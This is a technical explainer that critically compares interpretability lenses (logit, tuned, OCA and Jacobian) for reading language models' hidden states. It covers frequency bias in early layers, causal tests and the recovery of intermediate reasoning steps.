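The right angles in step 2 prevent the search from finding the same feature repeatedly. Each search uses a batch of 131,072 tokens and starts from one of the translator's singular vectors, which include the directions that A_ℓ stretches most. This starting point saves time because erasing a direction that A_ℓ shrinks to almost nothing can barely change the reading. The search can still miss the best direction and find it in a later round, which is why the results are sorted. The method takes a lot of compute, since a full set for Pythia 410M requires 1,024 searches at each of its 24 layers.

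At layer 18 of that model, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a Spearman correlation of 0.89. No direction had a strong influence on the lens and a weak one on the model, though one would expect such directions if the translator used features that the model does not use.

Erasing even the directions that hardly affected the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. The model may use these directions for computations that the lens doesn't detect. The experiment could also contribute to this difference, because the team erased each direction at every position at once. Later attention layers could combine the effects from many positions, whereas the lens reads one position at a time.

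Variance may also explain part of the 0.89 correlation. Erasing a direction moves the hidden state further if the state varies a lot along it, and a larger move will tend to change the outputs of both the lens and the model more, whatever the direction represents. Comparing directions with similar variance would show how much of the correlation remains.

### Stimulus-response alignment

Influence measures only the size of a change. Erasing a direction could make "worst" more likely under the lens and less likely in the model's output, and the two influences would still match. Belrose and colleagues also compared the directions in which the two distributions move, a measure they call stimulus-response alignment. The stimulus is the change in the lens's distribution after an intervention on the hidden state, and the response is the change in the model's final distribution.

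For each token i, let s_i be the logarithm of its new probability under the lens divided by its old one, and let r_i be the same for the model's output. Each token has a weight w_i, which is the probability the model gives it without the intervention. After subtracting the weighted average from each set of changes, the similarity is

similarity = Σ w_i s_i r_i / ( √Σ w_i s_i² · √Σ w_i r_i² )

The measure is the weighted correlation between the two sets of changes in log probability. It is 1 if the distributions move in the same direction and −1 if they move in opposite directions. The weights keep tens of thousands of rare tokens from dominating the result. Belrose and colleagues derive the measure from Aitchison geometry, which treats probability distributions as vectors.

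Take a vocabulary of three tokens and an intervention that halves the model's probability for "worst" and doubles it for "best". The table compares this response with three possible changes in the lens:

| | "worst" | "best" | "the" | Similarity to the model's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 50% → 25% | 25% → 50% | 25% → 25% | |
| Lens, example A | 40% → 20% | 20% → 40% | 40% → 40% | 1.00 |
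| Lens, example B | 40% → 20% | 20% → 20% | 40% → 60% | 0.73 |
| Lens, example C | 20% → 40% | 40% → 20% | 40% → 40% | −1.00 |

With base-2 logarithms, the model's changes are −1, 1 and 0. Their weighted average is −0.25, and subtracting it leaves −0.75, 1.25 and 0.25. In example A, the lens's probabilities differ from the model's before and after the intervention, but the similarity is perfect because the ratios are the same. In example B, the lost probability goes to the wrong token, but the similarity is still fairly high because "worst" has half the weight and falls in both distributions.

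For the interventions, the team took the ten most influential directions for each lens at each layer. They replaced the part of the hidden state in those directions with the corresponding part from a random other text, one position at a time. Because the model itself produced the inserted values, the altered state is less unusual than it would be after an arbitrary change. The team then averaged the similarities.

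In Pythia 160M, alignment was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. It rose in later layers with both lenses, as one would expect, since fewer layers remain to redirect the effect of the change.

However, the two lenses had different sets of ten directions, so the tuned lens's advantage could come from finding directions with simpler effects on the model, from reading those effects more accurately, or from both. The similarity also ignores size, so a lens could respond ten times as strongly as the model and still score 1. Size matters with other lenses too. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) studied the Jacobian lens, whose matrices come from the average effect of small changes on the final hidden states. It found three components that shifted the lens's readings by similar amounts, although their effects on the model's preference between two candidates differed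 more than sevenfold.

### A lens that keeps part of the later layers

The tuned lens did better than the logit lens, and the optimal constant attention (OCA) lens does better than both. Li and Janson (2024) introduced it in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. It runs the model's own later MLP layers and replaces only the output of each later attention layer with a learned constant. No further information can then reach the last position from other positions, so the lens shows whether the last position already holds enough information to produce the model's output.

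They tested both lenses on GPT-2, measuring, as Belrose and colleagues had, how closely the size of an intervention's effect on the lens correlated with the size of its effect on the model, and how similar the two effects were in direction. Because causal basis extraction had required a lot of computation and been unstable, they approximated the important directions using each lens's matrix and the covariance of the hidden states. The OCA lens scored significantly higher on both measures at all layers, and its advantage held for all five types of intervention, which included small random changes, removals and swaps.

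Li and Janson point out that a lens could respond to a change that does not affect the model's output. A direction in the state may only predict information that attention will bring from other positions in later layers. In text about France, for example, the state at the last position may reflect the general topic in early layers, while later layers copy the name "Paris" from an earlier sentence. A translator can learn to raise "Paris" whenever it detects the topic. Removing the topic from the state then changes the lens's reading, but the model still copies the name. The OCA lens can have the same problem, but it has far fewer learned weights with which to pick up such correlations.

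A lens can score better on these tests without being better at showing where a computation begins. The OCA lens lets the later MLP parts run, so its reading at layer 10 can include work that the model does at layer 20. In the extreme case, if the lens were the entire rest of the model, every intervention would affect the lens and the model identically, and both scores would be perfect. But the reading at every layer would be the model's final output, so every prediction would appear to begin at the bottom of the network.

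### From a sentiment prompt to a multiple-choice question

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* compares the tuned lens's readings with a test that needs no lens. Its prompts included four solved examples and had a fixed set of valid answers: the letters A to D for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and "positive" or "negative" for SST, a sentiment task. Under the tuned lens, the valid answers rose to the top ranks within roughly the first half of the network, and later layers reordered them. In Pythia 6.9B, the leading letter on MMLU kept changing, and on SST "positive" led on average until the last layer.

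If the model collects the possible answers before it chooses among them, a hidden state from the later phase should already be specific to one task's answers. The team tested this with activation patching, which replaces a hidden state from one run with one from another. They ran the model on an SST prompt and saved the hidden state at one layer, at the last position before the answer. Then they ran the model on an MMLU prompt, inserted the saved state at the same layer, again at the last position before the answer, and let the model continue. They repeated this at different layers and recorded whether the answer was an MMLU letter, a sentiment word or something else.

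When the inserted state came from an early layer, Pythia 6.9B still answered with a letter. This makes sense because the states at all the other positions still described the MMLU question, and later attention layers could read the options from them. When the inserted state came from a layer past the middle of the transition, the model answered the MMLU question with "positive" or "negative".

The team used the tuned lens to predict the layer of this switch by finding the first layer at which the valid answers took all the top ranks. These were the top four tokens for MMLU's four letters and the top two for SST's two words. The average layer matched the switch in behavior well in GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B. The patching results don't depend on any trained map, so the match is independent evidence that the lens detects a real change in those three models.

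The prediction failed for Llama 3 8B, where the lens placed the transition too late. The rule seems to have caused this. On SST, the lens ranked "neutral" among the top two tokens, although it wasn't a valid answer. In one example, "positive" and "neutral" were still the top two at layer 28 of this 32-layer model. On MMLU, three of the four letters reached the top four ranks, but a lowercase version of a letter sometimes took the remaining place. A looser rule might have matched the switch, but choosing one after seeing the results would make the check less convincing.

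The experiment locates the point after which the model no longer adopts the new task's answers. That point may come before or after the layer where the model settles on a particular word. An inserted state might represent only that the task is about sentiment and that the review was favourable, and later layers could turn this into "positive", so the output would still be a sentiment word. The state might also contain "positive" several layers before the switch, if the remaining attention layers could still overwrite it with a letter.

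### Early exit with the same lens

The other check in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* is early exit, which stops the model at a middle layer and outputs the top-ranked token there. The study measured how often this token matched the model's final choice. For factual answers of two or three tokens, the match rate in the early layers was much higher for the later tokens than for the first, especially for the last token of each answer in Pythia 6.9B. This agrees with the study's finding that the first token of a longer answer has the latest onset.

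The study presents these experiments as validation, but it used the tuned lens to decode the token at each exit, so the match rate and the onset layer both summarize the same rankings. If a translator ranks an answer first before the model has computed it, the onset will be early and the match rate high.

The match rates show how often one could skip the remaining layers, apply a translator and still get the same token. This is useful for making a model faster, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether the model or the translator produced the answer.

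### Features that lead to an answer

A direction that both the lens and the model use may still represent something other than the answer. Suppose the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the hidden state at layer 10 represents the tower, and an MLP at layer 20 uses this to add "Paris". A translator for layer 10 can learn to turn the tower's direction into a high score for "Paris", because the two appear together in its training text. The lens would then show "Paris" ten layers before the model computes it.

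The tests described above wouldn't reveal this. Erasing the tower's direction would lower the probability of "Paris" in both the lens and the model, so the direction would strongly influence both, and the two distributions would move the same way. Patching the state from layer 10 into a different prompt could also produce "Paris", because layer 20 could still supply it. A single matrix can't store every fact stored in a model, so the lens is more likely to supply common associations than obscure ones.

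*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* is more optimistic, saying that a lens trained on the model's own output can't learn information beyond what the model has already computed. That is true once all the layers have run, but not at layer 10, because the lens's training target also reflects what layers 11 and above compute.

In the paper's experiments on hidden Markov sequences, lenses trained on the output of models such as Qwen 3.5 9B gave readings at early to middle layers that were closer to the true next-token probabilities than the model's final output was. The model may form a good estimate in its middle layers that later layers distort. The translator may also have improved the estimate. If the model's errors vary irregularly from one sequence to the next, an affine map can't reproduce all of them, and fitting it to many outputs could average some of them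 away. Deciding between these explanations would require changing the middle-layer estimate and seeing whether the later layers respond.

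## What the tuned lens reports in the earliest layers

After one or two layers, a hidden state may contain little about the next token except what follows from the current one. The translator still gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and in that case its training determines those probabilities. The token it ranks first may be one the model would never predict.

### The best output without information

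Suppose a layer's hidden states contain no information about the model's final output. The lens can then do no better than give the same distribution q for every text. Let π_i be the share of cases in which context i occurs, p_i the model's final distribution in that context, and p̄ the average of these distributions:

p̄(v) = Σ π_i p_i(v)

The training loss for q is the average of D(p_i ‖ q) over contexts. Each logarithm in it splits into two parts:

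log₂( p_i(v) / q(v) ) = log₂( p_i(v) / p̄(v) ) + log₂( p̄(v) / q(v) )

The part with p̄(v)/q(v) is the same in every context, so averaging over contexts replaces its weights p_i(v) with p̄(v). This gives

average of D(p_i ‖ q) = average of D(p_i ‖ p̄) + D(p̄ ‖ q)

The choice of q affects only the last term, which is zero if q equals p̄ and positive otherwise. So the best constant output is p̄, the average of the model's final distributions.

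Take a vocabulary of three tokens and two contexts that are equally common:

| | "the" | "worst" | "Paris" | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final output in one context | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | worst |
| Final output in the other | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | Paris |
| Best constant output | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | the |

The lens ranks "the" first in both contexts, but the model ranks it first in neither. In each context the divergence between them is 0.6 · log₂(0.6/0.3), or 0.6 bits. "The" adds nothing to this because the lens and the model give it the same probability. If the lens instead favoured "worst", with the output (0.4, 0.55, 0.05), the average loss would rise to about 1.1 bits, because KL divergence is large when the lens gives a very low probability to a token that is likely under the model.

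Real text follows the same pattern across many more contexts. "The" is plausible in a great many of them, while "Paris" is likely in only a few, so averaging favours "the". The order of the two distributions in the loss also affects the result. The lenses in *L³* minimise D(q ‖ p), which heavily penalises giving probability to tokens to which the model assigns almost none. With this loss, the best constant output in the example puts all its probability on "the", the only token possible in both contexts.

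If the hidden state contains some information, such as the identity of the current token, the same derivation applies separately to each group of contexts that share it. The best reading at a position holding "of" is the average of the model's final distributions after "of", which probably ranks "the" first as well. An affine map can only approximate these per-token averages.

A translator can produce a nearly constant output by shrinking A_ℓ towards zero, or by making b_ℓ so long that the hidden state hardly matters after normalisation. A long bias seems more likely, since training starts with A_ℓ as the identity matrix and penalises moving away from it.

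### Frequent tokens at the first layer

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that frequent tokens dominate the tuned lens's early readings. The team grouped tokens by how often they occur in English Wikipedia. The ten most frequent tokens make up 23–25% of the text, and the tokens outside the top thousand make up 35–40%. The team then ran four models on Wikipedia paragraphs cut off at random points and recorded the frequency group of the lens's top token at each layer.

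In Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the tuned lens's top tokens at the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions. Tokens outside the thousand most frequent ranked first for about 10% of the passages in early layers, a share that rose by around 300% by the final layer. Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and GPT-2 XL showed a similar trend.

Most of these early predictions changed in later layers. The team measured a "decision flip rate", the share of top tokens at a given layer that differ from the model's final prediction. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the rate was almost 80% when the top token was one of the ten most frequent tokens, and close to 100% when it was outside the thousand most frequent.

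The study concludes that the model itself starts with statistical guesses and refines them as it takes in more context. In the first layers, attention has gathered little information from earlier positions, and computation has not yet reached the middle layers, where earlier research locates much of the model's factual knowledge. The study argues that, without this information, the best strategy is to predict a common token, and that pretraining leads the model to do this.

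However, pretraining scores only the final output, so a model's first hidden state can decode to nonsense without raising the loss, as long as later layers can use it. The tuned lens is trained with a separate loss at every layer, which directly rewards predicting the average distribution where information is lacking. The argument that this prediction is the best strategy therefore fits the training of the lens better than the training of the model.

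Training still puts some pressure on the model's early layers to favour common tokens. Each layer adds to a running sum, so a layer can lower the final loss by adding something that favours these tokens, and later layers can leave it there. Which layers do this has to be found by experiment. The derivation shows only that the tuned lens would favour common tokens at the first layer even if the model had not yet done so.

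The first-layer readings are not fully constant. A constant lens would rank the same token first for every passage, but several tokens ranked first in Pythia. Constant guesses would also match the final prediction less often. If the lens's top token were a common one unrelated to the text, it would match the model's final prediction no more often than the model predicts "the", its most frequent final prediction. "The" makes up 4–5% of the corpus, and would make up roughly 5–7% of final predictions if the model overpredicts it by the same factor as the ten most frequent tokens together. The flip rate implies that about 20% of the first-layer predictions from those ten tokens were still the top prediction at the final layer. By this rough estimate, the readings contain some information about the text, though the current token alone might supply it.

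### The study's checks for a frequency bias

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* considers the possibility that the lens produces the frequent tokens, and offers three arguments against it.

Researchers averaged the probability that each lens gave every token in the vocabulary over many passages, then compared these averages with those at the model's final layer. At the four intermediate layers they plotted for Pythia 6.9B, the tuned lens's averages matched the final layer's, while the logit lens greatly underestimated the probability of frequent tokens in early layers. The researchers concluded that the tuned lens doesn't place extra probability on frequent tokens.

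But the constant lens in the example would pass this check. It gives "the" an average probability of 0.4, exactly as the model does, even though it always ranks "the" first and the model never does. The model's final layer concentrates probability on a different word in each context, and an average over contexts can't show this.

The training loss also pushes the averages together. If we ignore normalisation and the weight penalty, the derivative of the loss with respect to b_ℓ is proportional to

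Σ u_v ( q̄_ℓ(v) − p̄(v) )

where u_v is the token's column in W_U and q̄_ℓ is the lens's average distribution at layer ℓ. Training stops changing b_ℓ only when this sum is zero, and matching averages make it zero. A close match is thus what one would expect from successful training at any layer, however little the layer contains.

The study next argues that because the same loss trains the translators at all layers, any preference it created for frequent tokens should make them dominate at every layer, but they dominate only in the early ones. This rules out a preference of fixed strength, but not a default that weakens as information becomes available. In the example, if the hidden state identified the context, the lens could bring the loss to zero by outputting (0.4, 0.6, 0) or (0.4, 0, 0.6). The same loss therefore favours "the" at an uninformative layer and "worst" or "Paris" at an informative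 one.

The third argument comes from a test of whether the lens learns good transformations only for frequent tokens, which might happen because KL divergence weights each token by its probability. The team trained new translators in which "the" contributed a thousandth of its usual amount to the loss, intending it to count about as much as a token ranked between 101st and 1,000th in frequency. (The reduction was stronger than intended. Those 900 tokens make up 16–21% of the corpus, or about 0.02% each, and a thousandth of the share of "the" is about 0.005%.) In Pythia 6.9B, "the" was still the second most common top token in the early layers, and tokens ranked between 101st and 1,000th came first much less often. The team took this as evidence that the early hidden states really do favour "the".

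The strength of this evidence depends on how the masking worked. If it multiplied the term for "the" by 0.001 at every position, the best constant output would give each token a probability proportional to its average probability times its weight. In the example, "the" would get less than 0.1% and the other two tokens almost 50% each. Even with a fully informative hidden state, the best output would rank "the" first only where the model's final output gave it more than about 99.9%. A fully trained lens would therefore almost never rank "the" first, whatever the hidden state contained. The lens often did rank "the" first, so either training stopped well short of the best solution or the masking worked in some other way.

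It may instead have removed most of the positions at which "the" was the next token. The model also gives "the" a substantial probability at many positions where another word follows, and those positions would still train the lens to predict it. In the example, "the" is never the model's top prediction, so removing the positions where it is would remove nothing and leave the average unchanged.

The experiment changed the weight of only one token, "the". The other nine tokens in the most frequent group kept their full weight, so the group could have kept dominating the early layers even if "the" had disappeared. Frequent tokens may also share a direction in W_U, in which case a bias that raises "and" and "of" will also raise "the". The experiment makes it less likely that "the" ranks first merely because of its own large term in the loss, but the translator could still have learned a default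 from the rest of the training signal.

### A gain that comes from the bias

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, also examines the translators themselves, comparing the logit lens, the tuned lens and its own Jacobian lens layer by layer. The figure for this comparison doesn't specify the model, but the paper's default is Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model whose weights are not public. The paper numbers layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth.

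Each lens has a direction in the residual stream for each vocabulary token. In the logit lens, this is the token's column in W_U, and in the tuned lens, it is that column as changed by A_ℓ. The team computed the cosine similarity between the two directions for each token and averaged it over the vocabulary. They also ran both lenses on held-out text and measured how often the top tokens agreed and how much the distributions differed, using a symmetric version of KL divergence.

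From layer 0 to layer 33, the two lenses' token directions were very similar, with a cosine of around 0.9, but their top tokens almost never agreed and their distributions were far apart. The bias vector b_ℓ explains the discrepancy, because it has no effect on the cosine. When the team removed it from the tuned lens, the divergence between the two lenses fell almost to zero. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26°, but the near-zero divergence shows that this difference in direction hardly affected the readings.

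Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens's matrix is effectively the identity in these layers and that its advantage over the logit lens comes from the bias alone, "which means it is ignoring the input". By the usual measure, closeness to the model's final output, the tuned lens did best at every depth. As the derivation shows, the tuned lens can reach a fairly low loss at an uninformative layer with a constant, whereas the logit lens cannot correct a poor reading.

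The conclusion about the input is correct for the advantage but too strong for the reading as a whole. With A_ℓ equal to the identity, and leaving normalisation aside, a token's score is

score(v) = u_v · h_ℓ + u_v · b_ℓ

The second part is the same for every text, but the first still depends on the hidden state. The formula resembles Bayes' rule in logarithms, which adds the evidence for a hypothesis to its prior probability. If b_ℓ supplies realistic prior odds for each token, the tuned lens can reveal weak evidence in h_ℓ that the logit lens would obscure by ranking thousands of rare tokens higher. Suppose b_ℓ adds 3 to the score of "the" and nothing to "worst" or "Paris", and the hidden state adds at most 1 to either of those two. Then "the" ranks first in every context, but the text still determines whether "worst" or "Paris" comes second.

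So the larger the bias, the less the reading depends on the text. If b_ℓ is ten times as long as the part of h_ℓ that varies between texts, that part makes up only about a tenth of the vector that reaches W_U. The bias could be this large even though the matrix is close to the identity.

A matrix that stays close to the identity in the early layers does not prove that those layers lack information that a different matrix could extract. The weight penalty and short training in the standard recipe favour such a matrix. If Gurnee and colleagues trained their tuned lens in a similar way, the matrix may have stayed close to the identity because changing it would not have reduced the loss, or because the reductions were too small to overcome the penalty in the time available. Longer training with a weaker penalty would help to distinguish the two explanations.

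### A constant score in GPT-2

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a LessWrong post by a self-described beginner, tested the Jacobian lens and the logit lens on 60 prompts and showed how much a fixed vector can improve early readings. GPT-2's output step adds a constant to each token's score that varies by token but not by text, probably through the learned offset in its final LayerNorm. Any lens that reuses this step includes the same constants. Over a sample of 300,000 tokens, the constants had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of token frequency, close to the 0.67 that another LessWrong user had estimated.

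At the lowest layer, the logit lens gave the model's final choice a median rank of 43 in a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Subtracting a constant that doesn't depend on the prompt worsened the median rank to 910, so the constant accounted for much of the good early rank. A rank of 910 is still much better than the 25,000 or so expected from a random order, but the improvement may not all come from information about the text, because the average hidden state also gives each token a fixed score, which the subtraction left in place.

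In a more extreme case from the post, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens at seven of 11 layers with only the largest 1% of its weights kept. But only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts, and these were generic filler such as commas and spaces. A lens can therefore score well on the rank of the right answer while hardly responding to the prompt.

The experiment is small, AI tools helped write its code, and it didn't include a tuned lens. But it shows that a single vector passed through W_U can raise the logits of thousands of tokens roughly in line with their frequency. A translator's bias goes through the same matrix, so it could do this too.

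### What would separate the two explanations

The two measurements are compatible. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* recorded which tokens rank first, and Gurnee and colleagues recorded which part of the translator accounts for its difference from the logit lens. Both findings would be true of a lens whose bias raises frequent tokens. Their interpretations conflict, because *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* attributes the early readings to the model, while Gurnee and colleagues attribute them to a constant learned by the lens. The results also come from different models and depths, and Gurnee and colleagues don't report which tokens the bias favoured. The claim that the bias produces the frequent tokens in Pythia is therefore an inference, though a natural one.

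The simplest test is to set b_ℓ to zero in the public Pythia translators that *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* used and repeat the comparison, which requires no new training. If the share of frequent tokens at the first layer then fell from over 75% to the low level seen with the logit lens, the bias would be responsible. If the share stayed high, it would have to come from something the matrix extracts from the hidden states.

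However, removing the bias from a trained lens is a slightly unfair test of the matrix, because training adjusted the two together. A bias-only lens, which Belrose and colleagues define before introducing the tuned lens, avoids this problem. If it matched the full lens's loss and top tokens at layer 1, the learned matrix would be unnecessary there. But a bias-only lens still takes the hidden state as input, so a good match wouldn't show that the output doesn't depend on the text.

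A lens with no access to the hidden state provides a baseline for measuring how much the tuned lens gains from that state. The baseline needs no training, because its best output is the average of the model's final distributions. The gain is the baseline's loss minus the tuned lens's loss, in bits. In the three-token example, the baseline's loss is 0.6 bits, so a tuned lens with the same loss gains nothing, and one with a loss of 0.2 bits gains 0.4 bits. The share of top-ranked tokens that are frequent would be a poor substitute, because a lens that always ranked "the" first would have a share of 100% without using the hidden state.

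A better baseline for the first layer would average the final distributions separately for each current token. The hidden state contains the current token before the model does any processing, so only an improvement over this baseline would indicate that the model had begun to use the wider context. If the first-layer lens did no better, its prediction of "the" after "of" could be explained by the current token and the averages the lens learned, without supposing that the model was guessing.

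These controls measure what the lens takes from the state, but they don't show where in the model the preference for frequent tokens arises. Since b_ℓ approximates the later layers' average output, it may favour frequent tokens at layer 1 because later layers add this preference, and the lens shows it early. One could check this by averaging the outputs of all the later layers over many texts and comparing the result with b_ℓ. The logit lens tends to underestimate frequent tokens in Pythia's early layers, which fits this explanation because the logit lens adds nothing for later layers. But the preference could also already be present in coordinates that W_U doesn't decode. To distinguish the two explanations, one could remove the early layers' average contribution and see whether the model's final output gives frequent tokens less probability.

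## Whether the lenses show intermediate steps or the coming answer

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". A model has to work out that the animal is a spider before it can answer "8". "Spider" is an intermediate concept because the word appears in neither the prompt nor the output. A lens that showed "spider" at one layer and "8" at a later one would reveal the order of the steps. The tuned lens may show "8" at both layers, just as it could show "Paris" too early in the Eiffel Tower example.

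### How a trained lens can skip a step

The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. Let s be the strength of the "spider" feature in a hidden state, which is 1 where the model represents a spider and 0 elsewhere. Let q be 1 if the text asks for a number of legs and 0 otherwise. The later layers keep s as the score of "spider" and compute the score of "8" from both features:

final score of "8" = 3 · s · q

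For simplicity, the lens has to guess this score from s alone. The linear guess with the smallest squared error is c · s, where

c = (average of s · 3sq) / (average of s²) = 3 × (share of spider states where the text asks for legs)

If that share is 90%, c is 2.7, and in every spider state the lens gives "8" a score of 2.7 and "spider" a score of 1. It ranks "8" first even though the layers that compute "8" have not run yet.

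The tuned lens minimises KL divergence instead of squared error, but it also learns which outputs tend to follow which states. Whether it skips "spider" and shows "8" depends heavily on the assumption that 90% of spider states come from questions about legs. If most came from stories about spiders and only 1% from questions about legs, the lens would give "8" a score of 0.03 and show "spider". A high share is more plausible at the last word of a question, where representing a spider would be of little use except for answering.

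A real translator can also use the question itself. "Number of legs" makes a small number likely, and "spider" makes "8" more likely than other numbers. The translator can add these two contributions.

### What an affine map can compute

A matrix can turn one direction into another, which is enough to send "spider" to "8" and "ant" to "6". It can also add up evidence from several features. But it can't compute a result that depends on how two features combine, such as exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of them is present. Let a and b each be 0 or 1. Leaving normalisation aside, the lens's score for "yes" minus its score for "no" has the form

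d(a, b) = αa + βb + c

and therefore

d(0, 0) + d(1, 1) = α + β + 2c = d(1, 0) + d(0, 1)

For exclusive-or, both terms on the left would have to be negative and both terms on the right positive. That is impossible, since the two sums are equal.

Another of Gurnee and colleagues' prompts comes close to this case. It lists a series of choices between A and B that ends with A, and it states whether the last outcome made the model happy or sad. The model should repeat its choice if it was happy and switch if it was sad. If an experimenter also varied the last choice, the right letter would be an exclusive-or of the two facts:

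| Last choice | Outcome | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | happy | A |
| A | sad | B |
| B | happy | B |
| B | sad | A |

An affine lens can't get all four cases right if the hidden state holds the last choice and the outcome only as separate features. If a tuned lens did get all four right at some layer, the model must have begun to combine the two by then. Success at an early layer on such a task would be much better evidence of early computation than an early "8", which a lens can produce by association.

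### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues designed a lens that doesn't learn from correlations between states and outputs. They measured how the model's final hidden states respond when the hidden state at a middle layer changes by a tiny amount. The derivatives of one vector with respect to another form a matrix called the Jacobian. For each layer, the team averaged this matrix over many texts, over each position t, and over every position t′ from t onwards:

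J_ℓ = average of ∂h_L(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

The Jacobian lens then applies the model's own output step:

JacobianLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm( J_ℓ h_ℓ ) · W_U

The formula has no bias vector, and it gives the logit lens when J_ℓ is replaced with the identity matrix. The default version for Claude Sonnet 4.5 stops at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise.

In the spider illustration, the derivative of the score for "8" with respect to s is 3q. This derivative is averaged over texts in general, with or without spiders, so if one text in a thousand asks for a number of legs, the average is 0.003. The derivative for "spider" is 1, which is much larger, so a spider state reads as "spider". The trained lens gave a different answer because it learned about "spider" only from texts where s was 1, and the question about legs was common in those texts.

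The Jacobian lens can still skip a step that the model performs in nearly every text. If almost all texts were prompts for a number of legs, the average derivative would be close to 3 and the lens would show "8" too.

Because the average includes later positions, a high-ranked token is one that the state tends to make the model output, either immediately or later. The lens therefore doesn't show at which layer the next-token prediction appears, which the other two lenses are used to estimate.

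Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the concepts the lens shows. Each token has a direction in the lens, and they swapped the hidden state's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" directions at every position, leaving the rest of the state unchanged. The model's answer changed from "8" to "6". Across 50 two-step factual prompts, with replacement concepts chosen at random from the same category, the answer that matched the replacement ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

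The swap could also succeed if the direction for "spider" already contained some of "8". To check this, the team also swapped the answers directly and compared the depths at which each swap took effect. Swapping the intermediates took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier. If the "spider" direction had worked only by carrying part of the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. The result suggests that the model uses the intermediate before it computes the answer.

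Arithmetic shows the order of the steps in more detail. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the Jacobian lens on Opus 4.5 first ranked 21 at the top about 71% of the way through the network, then 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching, which doesn't need a lens, located the steps at the same depths. A lens that ranked 49 at the top halfway through this network would be predicting the answer before the model had computed it.

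### Recovering known intermediates

Gurnee and colleagues compared the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens on the same prompts. In one prompt, the model had to identify Mars to reach the answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but showed fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58 (on the paper's scale from 0 to 100). The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 on.

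According to the team, the tuned lens uses early signals to predict what kind of token the answer will be, then shows the most likely token of that kind. "Red" is a reasonable guess for many questions about colour, so the lens may have shown it without using any information about Mars. Changing the prompt so that the planet has a different colour would test this. If the lens still showed "red" at layer 38, its output would come from the type of question. If it showed the new colour, it would be using information about the planet, though the model might not yet have computed the answer.

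For a larger comparison, the team assembled six types of prompt, involving multi-step facts, associations, several languages, the order of arithmetic operations, rhyming poetry and typing errors. Each prompt had an intermediate that the model should compute but that appears in neither the input nor the predicted output. A lens counted as recovering the intermediate at cutoff k if, at one chosen position, it ranked that word among its top k tokens in any layer. The team combined the results for different values of k into a score, which is 1 for a lens that always ranks the intermediate first.

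The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six types. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step facts and associations and substantial for the other four. The tuned lens scored below both and recovered almost nothing for associations and poetry. At the positions where the team applied the lenses for those two types, the next token is a full stop or a line break, so a lens trained to predict it is unlikely to rank anything meaningful near the top.

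The test is somewhat unfavourable to the tuned lens, because the lens is trained to match the model's final output and every intermediate differs from that output. But the logit lens uses the same output step and still did better. The two lenses differ only in the translator, so training it must have made the intermediates harder to see.

In some layers, the intermediates "Mars", "big" and "nine" still appeared in the tuned lens, but below many likely outputs. A researcher who already knows to look for "Mars" could track its rank even where "red" comes first. This is less useful for discovering an unknown intermediate, because there is no obvious reason to pick "Mars" from the lower part of the list.

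Because the search covers every layer, the score also doesn't show in which layer an intermediate first appears. The logit lens could score well using only the upper layers, where it works best. The team's individual examples are better evidence that the Jacobian lens finds intermediates in earlier layers, but there are only six.

### Removing and swapping the intermediates

Each lens also has its own direction for a token such as "spider". Gurnee and colleagues set the hidden state's component along that direction to zero and measured the KL divergence between the model's normal and altered outputs. For multi-step facts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions. In a second test, on three sizes of model, swapping two intermediate steps changed the model's answer to the expected one substantially more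 often with the Jacobian lens.

The removal test favours the Jacobian lens because its directions come from derivatives of the model's final states, so removing them should have a large effect whether or not they represent the right concept. The swap test is more convincing because it requires a specific effect. After "ant" replaces "spider", the model has to output "6", not just something other than "8".

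These results don't contradict those from causal basis extraction, which showed that the model also uses the directions that most affect the tuned lens's output. Those directions could represent anything, whereas Gurnee and colleagues tested the direction for one named concept.

### Agreement with the output and between lenses

The order reverses when the lenses are measured by their agreement with the model's own next-token distribution. The tuned lens did best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens did worst, with a higher KL divergence than the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this poor agreement as an advantage, because they don't want the lens to anticipate the output. But a lens that returned noise would also agree poorly, so only the tests on known intermediates show that the Jacobian lens detects something else of interest.

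The team also compared the lenses with one another on held-out text:

| Depth | Agreement between the lenses |
|---|---|
| 0–33 | No two lenses agree on the top token, and none gives meaningful readings |
| About 38–58 | The Jacobian lens begins to recover intermediates, while the logit lens mostly doesn't |
| About 62–92 | The logit lens's readings approach those of the Jacobian lens, while the tuned lens differs from both |
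| Last few layers | All three show the model's next token |

Between layers 38 and 58, the cosine similarity between the directions of the logit lens and the Jacobian lens rose from near zero to about 0.7, but their top tokens still rarely matched. Lenses with similar directions therefore don't reliably show the same words.

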